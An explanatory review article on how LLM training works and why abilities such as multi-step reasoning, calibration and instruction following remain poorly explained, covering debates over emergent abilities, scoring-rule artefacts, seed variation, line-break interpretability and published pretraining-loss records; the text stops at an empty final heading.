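# Why reasoning, calibration and instruction following in large language models are still poorly explained

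## How a language model is trained, and what explaining an ability means

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. It is trained mostly by predicting the next word of existing documents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have also gone through several other kinds of training. They reason in several steps, are often about as accurate as they are confident, and follow instructions, although predicting the next word does not directly require any of these abilities. Researchers can describe the training exactly and measure the abilities, but they can only partly explain how the training produces them.

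Language models can do far more than these accounts explain. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859; the proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of deep learning to emerge, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they call the scientific understanding of neural networks "primitive" and observe that engineers still train them with methods found largely by trial and error.

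### From text to a base model

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives only those numbers, so it has no direct access to the letters in a word or the layout of a page.

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of network built as a fixed stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer adds to every vector. Attention heads first add information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the stack again for the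 next one. Every token therefore passes through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard.

Pretraining sets the parameters. The model works through a huge collection of text, and at each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The loss measures the error over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t*, given all tokens before *t*)

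A model that gives the actual next token a probability of one half every time has a loss of 0.69. If it gives that token a probability of only one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6, so a lower loss means better predictions. After each batch of text, the program calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves it a small step that way. A model could also lower its loss by memorising the training text, so researchers usually report the loss on text not used in training. This is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. The model produced by this stage is called a base model.

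The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish the whole training process. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of its models. It first trained its larger base model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. It then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage it calls midtraining, and on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors.

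The material selected for midtraining deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, to prepare the model for later stages of training. A recent base model may therefore have trained on examples of the abilities that researchers later find in it, so it is harder than it used to be to show that nobody taught the model those abilities.

### From a base model to a chatbot

A base model continues text. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. Post-training is all training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers, and it makes the answer the likely continuation. Verma's handbook for practitioners, *What Broke & Why* (2026), sorts post-training methods by what they teach and by who or what does the judging.

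Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same kind of next-token loss as pretraining. The model learns the form of a good response from these examples. When the prompts are instructions, researchers call this instruction tuning.

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes three steps: people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make responses with high predicted scores more probable. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, omits the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

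For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to, say, a mathematics problem. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the basic form of the method, nobody specifies the steps that lead to the final answer. Developers usually use this method to make reasoning models, which write a long text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

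The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through all three kinds of training in this order. Post-training took about nine days, including time spent repeating the same stage with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues say the repeated runs were needed because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped for anyone to choose the settings in advance.

### Reasoning, instruction following and calibration

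Multi-step reasoning means answering a question whose answer depends on intermediate results. If three pens cost two euros, the price of twelve pens depends on the fact that twelve is four times three. A model can write that intermediate result in its chain of thought, or compute it inside its layers and write only "eight euros".

Instruction following is the ability to fulfil a written request, including conditions such as "in two sentences" or "without naming the author". The ability is interesting mainly when it extends to kinds of request that were not in the instruction-tuning data.

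Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To check calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. The invented figures below show two models that each answer 300 questions.

| Confidence | Answers given | Correct, well-calibrated model | Correct, overconfident model |
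|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 68 |

The overconfident model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 8, 15 and 22 percentage points. The average gap, here 15 points, is a common summary of miscalibration. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident is perfectly calibrated. "Confidence" can mean the probability that the model gives to an answer, the probability it gives to the word "true" when a prompt asks whether its own answer is correct, or a percentage that it writes out. Because these can differ, a measurement of calibration needs to specify which one it uses.

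### Two meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often call such abilities emergent, in two different senses. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the sense of "abrupt". It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then climb.

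Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes sudden jumps on tests such as arithmetic. It also includes reasoning, instruction following and calibration, but in these cases what emerges with size is that a technique begins to help. Prompts that elicit a chain of thought beat ordinary prompts only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made models worse if they had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Asking a model whether its own answer was true became the better-calibrated method only at 52 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues did not treat these thresholds as fixed, and they reported that another team soon induced instruction following in smaller models of a different design. They found "few compelling explanations" for why abilities emerge in this way. "Emergent" is still used to mean appearing abruptly, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),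 which adds that other researchers dispute the suddenness.

The other sense of "emergent" is "not explicitly trained for". It does not refer to size or speed, and an ability can be emergent in either sense without the other. Researchers trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. Nobody had trained it to represent a board, but the representation did not involve a jump with scale. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes a reverse case, eight-digit addition with written intermediate results. Researchers fine-tuned models specifically to write those results, and this helped only models with at least 40 million parameters.

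Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to both uses. In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a few summary variables predict its behaviour, as a fluid's bulk properties do without any record of its molecules. A jump in a test score is not evidence of such organisation. A computer program may also start working only when someone adds its last control loop, and people don't call that emergence. A lack of explicit training is not sufficient evidence either, because a model trained on an enormous body of human writing may have seen questions similar to those in the test, and researchers have not conclusively ruled this out. Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence that a simpler description of the network, based on a few internal variables, explains or predicts what the model does.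 They are unsure whether even OthelloGPT meets this standard, since a later study described its board representation as a large bag of rules of thumb.

Their standard is demanding, and using "emergent" for sudden jumps does no harm as long as the sense is clear. Their point about evidence is more useful. Two models can get the same test score even if one uses a compact general method and the other uses thousands of special cases, but the difference will show on problems unlike those in the test.

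### Four questions, and one small example

Explaining an ability can mean predicting when it appears, in which models and after how much training, or identifying the computation inside the model that produces it. It can also mean saying why training finds that computation rather than another, or showing that the account holds for the largest models, when most of the detailed work uses small ones. Doing one of these may leave the others undone, as a modest skill called line breaking shows.

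Many documents, such as old emails and scanned court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model must predict where each line ends. It receives only token numbers and can't see the right-hand margin as a person can, so it needs some substitute for counting characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts these line breaks.

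The computation is the best-explained part. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model stores the running count as a position along a curve that lies almost entirely within six of the many dimensions of its vectors. Other heads in effect rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remains. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one test sentence, the line has room for "tin" but not for "aluminum".

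Gurnee and colleagues also intervened in the model, which gives stronger evidence than finding a correlation. When they deleted the dimensions that hold the count, predictions got much worse only where a line break was due. When they wrote a different count into those dimensions, the model broke the line at a different point. They also disrupted the prediction by inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. The characters drew the attention of some of the counting heads away from the previous line break. Some questions remain open, such as how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines of unequal length.

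Predicting which models have the skill is harder. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models with public weights on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Within the Pythia family, accuracy rose with size, from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. Size did not predict accuracy well across families. GPT-2-XL, several times larger than the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, reached 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that training data explains the difference, since some datasets contain more text with fixed line widths. This is a plausible guess, because the comparison did not vary the data while holding everything else constant.

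Training produces this computation partly because a line break is one more token to predict, and a model that counts characters has a lower loss on such documents. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a separate dimension for each possible count would waste space, a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, and a rippling curve is the best compromise in a simple mathematical model. These arguments explain why the solution is sensible, but not how training reached it step by step from random parameters, and the evidence comes from a finished model. Simon and colleagues see the same imbalance across the field, where researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks and more rarely explained how and why they form.

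The account holds only partly in other models. T-Tech found a similar curve in open models from several families, but the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, where it already appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best layer was 5 in one model, 11 in another and 18 in a third. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same geometry in four related tasks, including tracking the depth of nested brackets and the position in a table. They found simple curves where a model can compute the quantity locally from the tokens, and more complicated or incoherent patterns where it has to combine information across positions or extract meaning. The open models in these two studies have at most about nine billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the strongest models of late 2026 break lines in the same way.

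## Three-digit addition and other sudden jumps on tests

Researchers found the computation for line breaking before they compared scores across models, but for addition the scores came first. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model, in eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how each size did on ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. A typical problem was "What is 48 plus 76?", and for three-digit addition the researchers drew both numbers at random from 0 to 999. The prompt included 50 solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

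| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 29.2% |

Six of the eight models scored below 1% on three-digit addition, the second largest scored 8%, and the largest scored 80%. OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is a line drawn between two models, one about thirteen times the size of the other. The largest model's score also depended on the prompt. It fell to 65.5% with one solved example and 34% with none, though even 34% is far above any smaller model's score.

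Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction first in their table of emergent abilities. On a related test that also includes two-digit multiplication, scores rose above near zero at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but only at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family. They found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In three model families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

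In another test on the list, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and OpenAI's researchers suspected the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right. Google's PaLM has the same design but beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's flat scores did not show a limit of the design.

Jumps were common but far from universal. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, by the shape of their curves. They classed 67 as jumps and 58 as smooth. On another 45, every model scored at chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions. Several tasks called "simple arithmetic" were among the smooth ones.

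These model sizes no longer apply to newer models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models on simple addition, and the three with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% right. The size at which a model learns to add therefore depends on how its developers train it. More training data is the most likely reason for the change, since GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many as Olmo 3's larger base model, but the models also differ in design.

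### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. They start from scaling laws, the regularities by which the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer follows such a law, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one:

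loss per token = (N/c)^α

If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, this loss is −log p, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that the tokens are independent. Then:

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

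For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures come apart:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates two errors in five, but its score hardly changes. Between the second and third, it eliminates two more, and its score rises by 32 points. Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on a test of 200 questions. If there are also few large models to plot, the curve looks like a step.

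To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues ran four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They saw the familiar jumps when they scored exact answers, but steady improvement with size when they counted how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the same outputs. When they added more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. Four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, and their sizes again left a large gap below 175 billion parameters.

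The usual score on a multiple-choice test also has a threshold, even when the model doesn't have to produce an exact string of tokens. The model earns a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing, and raising it further to 0.51 earns the whole point. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this rule with the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared. For a two-way choice, the Brier score is the squared distance between 1 and the probability of the correct option.

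Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as they grew. The same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set of up to ten correctly.

The most quoted figure from this work is that over 92% of the jumps researchers had labelled on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Either rule could have produced the jumps, but the figure doesn't measure how many disappeared on re-scoring, which covered only the two arithmetic tasks and some of LaMDA's tasks. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the paper concludes only that some of the claimed jumps look like mirages and does not rule out real ones.

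### Which jumps remain under a smoother measure

Wei and colleagues had already looked at the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps. On all six, the loss on the correct answer fell across the small models whose scores stayed flat, as the metric argument requires. But on the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss also began to fall faster at the model size where the score jumped. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together up to a certain model size and then separated. A smooth score shows that the small models were learning something, but it does not explain why the loss starts to fall faster or why the probabilities separate at a particular size.

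Wei and colleagues also re-scored three written tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this reply. Two of the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, compare stretches of words with a reference answer, and in the simulations both reacted sharply to small changes in the error rate.

GPT-3's own results are a harder problem for the formula. If the answer to a three-digit problem has four digits, a score of 80% implies that the model gets each digit right about 95% of the time. At that rate, it would get a five-digit answer right 76% of the time, but GPT-3 scored about 25% on four-digit addition. Each digit was evidently harder to get right in a longer sum, so the extra digit alone does not explain the drop. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the error rate is not constant,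 but they use both assumptions as approximations.

The argument from compounding errors also depends on the tokenizer. Some models, including Llama 3, have single tokens for numbers such as "147". For these models, a three-digit answer can be one token, in which case exact match is already a per-token score. A jump on such answers would need another explanation.

Many scientists had more general doubts, and Quanta Magazine reported their view that the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One objection is that often only a fully correct answer is useful. A bill with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model that ignores all the other digits can still get it right every time. Counting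 wrong tokens is better for seeing whether models are improving, but exact match is better for deciding whether to rely on one. Someone making that decision can fairly say that GPT-3 became able to add as it grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Both sides in this dispute usually looked at one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied many training runs at each size that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. In training, the seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples.

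Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add long numbers. The models wrote the sum last digit first, with extra markers to show which digits belonged together, because earlier work had found that this helps transformers handle longer numbers than they trained on. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. The researchers varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 copies of each size. For a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, they trained 250.

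At many sizes, some copies could add 40-digit numbers well, others mostly failed, and few were in between. As size increased, the share of successful copies and their average score both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped from near zero to high at the size where success became more likely than failure.

A made-up example shows how this produces a sudden break. Suppose successful copies score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success is 10%, 40% and 80% at three increasing sizes. The average score over many copies would climb steadily, from 14% to 39% to 73%. But if a researcher trains only one copy per size, the most likely result is 5%, 5% and 90%. The curve can also be smooth if every copy happens to come from the successful group, because it then follows that group's slow improvement.

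Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in the counting task, using the same data and training settings. Of the 250 seeds, seed 93 gave the sharpest break and seed 205 the straightest line. Neither seed is special, because the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws.

One change was abrupt even across all the copies. In the smallest models, every copy failed at the longer sums, but at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, a group of copies succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone with one run per size would overestimate how large a model must be to learn to add in this way.

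They had scored exact answers, so the two groups might have been another product of the scoring rule. To check, they also used a continuous measure, taking the highest loss on any token in each test problem and averaging it over problems. An ordinary average over tokens would have hidden the failures, since one wrong digit among forty barely changes it. The two groups still appeared, which is good evidence that the copies had learned different things and that a scoring threshold had not split one continuous range of models.

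Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two small Qwen2.5 base models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the half-billion-parameter model. When 5% of the data was MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level every time with 10%.

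The runs' losses on the MMLU answers also split into groups, while their losses on the training text formed a single smooth hump. This suggests that the runs were similar in general quality and differed by chance in a specific skill. That skill was mostly answering in the right format, though, and the copies shared all their pretrained layers except the last. The experiment makes it plausible that chance affects jumps in real language models, but it doesn't show how much 80 separately trained copies of GPT-3 would have differed in arithmetic.

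In a third experiment, the groups consisted of models that applied different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and moving the main auxiliary verb. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. Moving the main auxiliary, the correct rule, turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero, so greater size had made the models consistent but had not determined which rule they applied.

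The results show discrete differences between models that a smoother score does not remove, which is evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues' view. They also show that the size at which one model's score jumps may be partly due to chance, so they challenge a simple reading of Wei and colleagues too. GPT-3's 8% at 13 billion parameters could be typical for that size, or it could have come from an unusually good or bad run.

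### Sudden changes during training

A jump can also happen within one model as it trains. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for one in a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The term "phase transition" comes from physics, where it describes abrupt changes such as water turning to vapour. During training, they tracked the length of the model's words, how many were real, and how varied its vocabulary was. They also compared its word statistics with a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. These measures changed together early in training, as the model began to produce words instead of fragments, but the loss curve showed no break at that point.

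Hong and Hong regard their measures as continuous and therefore safe from the metric argument, but this is doubtful for the count of real words. A five-letter word is correct only if all five characters are, so the count is a small-scale form of exact match, and a smooth gain per character would make correct words appear rather quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues would predict a break in such counts but not in the loss.

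Grokking, which Hong and Hong review, is a stronger example of a sudden change. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) first memorise their training problems and fail on new ones. Much later in training, they quickly learn to solve the new ones too. Follow-up work found that useful structure was building up inside the network while the test score was still flat. So even a real change in the method a model uses can develop gradually before it affects the score.

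### Forecasting scores from smaller models

If the metric argument fully explained the sudden jumps, larger models' scores would be easy to forecast. GPT-3's addition scores allow a rough test. According to the formula, the negative logarithm of whole-answer accuracy equals L × (N/c)^α. Scores from two models of known size are enough to fit the curve, and the forecast doesn't depend on the answer length L.

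The scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, 0.9% and 8.4%, give an exponent α of about −0.97. With that exponent, the forecast for 175 billion parameters is 82%, close to the actual score of 80%. This is only one forecast, so the match may be partly luck. The same calculation from the scores at 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters gives a forecast below 2% for 175 billion.

The second forecast fails because the small models gave too few correct answers to base it on. Scores of 0.75% and 0.9% are 15 and 18 correct answers out of 2,000, and a difference of three could easily be chance. About 40 of the problems would have contained a number below 10, so most of the small models' correct answers could have come from these easier cases. A much larger test, which Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, would reduce the noise, but it would not help if the small models were solving different problems from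 the ones the large model learned to solve.

The forecast also assumes a single model family. As with line breaking, size predicts scores poorly across families. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in design, including the way PaLM splits numbers into digits, may explain the gap, but nobody had varied these one at a time. Plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of size is one attempt to compare different families on a common scale.

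They classified performance as rising predictably on 58 of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks, or 28%, which gives a rough idea of how often simple extrapolation would have worked in 2022. The figure depends on judgement, since two of the researchers sorted the curves by eye. They counted a task about the periodic table as smooth, but Schaeffer and colleagues later used it as an example of a published jump.

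Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs two numbers, the probability that a run of a given size succeeds and the score that a successful run would get. In their counting task, the average score over all runs first fell and then rose again as the models became wider. Among successful runs it only rose, and the dip came from a lower chance of success, so a forecaster who had only the averages would have drawn the wrong conclusion about wider models. They also point to a source of evidence that takes less compute. Work by Snell and colleagues from 2024 shows that the jump can appear at a smaller size when models are fine-tuned on the task itself. This suggests that some small models have the capacity for a task but have seen too few examples of it.

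### What the scores leave open about addition

Scoring rules, gaps between model sizes and differences between runs explain much of the shape of these curves, but not how a model adds two numbers. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. GPT-3 therefore cannot have memorised most of its correct answers in those forms. The researchers also read the wrong answers and found that the model often failed to carry a 1, a mistake more typical of calculating than of looking up a stored result.

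Neither check shows what steps GPT-3 followed, or whether it used one general procedure for adding and carrying or many special cases. To find out, researchers have to examine what happens inside a network while it adds.

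## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and the abilities that came with it

Pretraining loss can be used to compare models of different sizes and designs, as long as they all predict the same text. AI companies rarely publish it for their strongest models, but on 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published it for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this number is key to understanding progress in AI, and that the many methods developers use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, pretraining builds the abilities and later training elicits them, though researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning does only that.

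OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In OpenAI's account, chain of thought became useful at around GPT-4's loss, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Aubard notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) that Pachocki did not name that model.

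### How large the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's measure is the usual pretraining loss with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. A loss of 0.91 means the correct token typically gets a probability of e^−0.91, or 40%, and a loss of 0.76 raises that to 47%.

This looks like a modest gain, but it accumulates over a long text:

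fall in loss per token = 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15 nats

fall over 1,000 tokens = 150 nats

the text becomes e^150, or about 10^65, times more probable

This number is large mostly because the text is long. On average, each token has become only 16% more probable. The same gain looks much smaller as a change in file size. A predictor can compress text by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and an ideal code for 1,000 tokens would shrink from about 1,313 bits to 1,096, a saving of 27 bytes.

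The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model got better at predicting. All 1,000 tokens might have become slightly easier to predict, or 970 might have stayed the same while the probability of each of the other 30 rose from 0.6% to 90%, which would also save about 150 nats. The second pattern would suggest that the model had learned something specific.

The calculation assumes that both models divide the text into the same tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for a new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good predictor's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 1.01. Without a correction, this increase would hide real progress.

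### Why better prediction could require reasoning

Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, calls next-word prediction on large data "massively multi-task learning". A model needs grammar to continue one sentence well, a fact about geography to continue another, and the result of a sum to continue a third.

Code offers clear examples of how pretraining rewards calculation even though nobody set it as a goal. Suppose a program defines a function that adds the numbers in a list and doubles the total, and a later line tests that the function returns 24 for the list 3, 4, 5. A model that can't work out the result might spread its probability evenly over 50 plausible numbers when predicting "24", for a loss of 3.9 nats on that token. A model that does the calculation and gives "24" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1 nats.

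But if one token in a thousand depends on a calculation like this, learning to do it lowers the average loss by only about 0.004, a fortieth of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. A model could lower its loss as much by learning how programmers usually name their variables. Lower loss therefore makes reasoning more likely but doesn't prove that any particular model reasons. The loss also has a lower limit, because some of a programmer's choices are unpredictable. Aubard reports that nobody knows what this limit is for OpenAI's code.

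### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They plotted the losses of 13 models by release date and fitted two connected straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

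The factor of seven is a rough estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss fell four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. The fit estimates two slopes and the date of the break from thirteen points, and the later line covers less than a year. The earlier slope also averages over an uneven period. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the fitted line falls in three and a half years, and then barely moved for a long time. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

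The test data are another reason for doubt, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, partly because developers now train their models on more code. Mowshowitz doubts this, and results from other models provide some evidence against it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open models on code, web text and miscellaneous material and found that the three measures correlated strongly.

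If the acceleration is real, it may be specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's losses, published on 4 December, are consistent with this. They also fell faster in 2026, but the change in trend is less clear. Techkoll reports that METR attributes this partly to Anthropic's loss having kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

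### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Several OpenAI models have almost the same pretraining loss, so comparing their abilities is a good test of how much the loss explains. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The ability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

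| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The chain of thought that helps o3 answer questions can't lower its loss, because the loss is measured on text that someone else has already written.

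Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but emphasises that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least the model can do but not the most. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

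Ivanov also estimated how much ability changes when the loss stays the same, using 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula with two inputs, the base model's loss and the release date, accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best open models. Loss is therefore a useful predictor of general ability, but a large part of recent progress came from something other than lower loss. The release date only stands in for whatever developers improved in that time, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

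Pretraining loss fell faster in early 2026. The ability indexes should also have risen faster if lower loss translated directly into ability, but they did not. According to Techkoll, METR tentatively suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss stays flat, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they owe to lower loss and how much to better use of tokens.

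### What scaling laws predict

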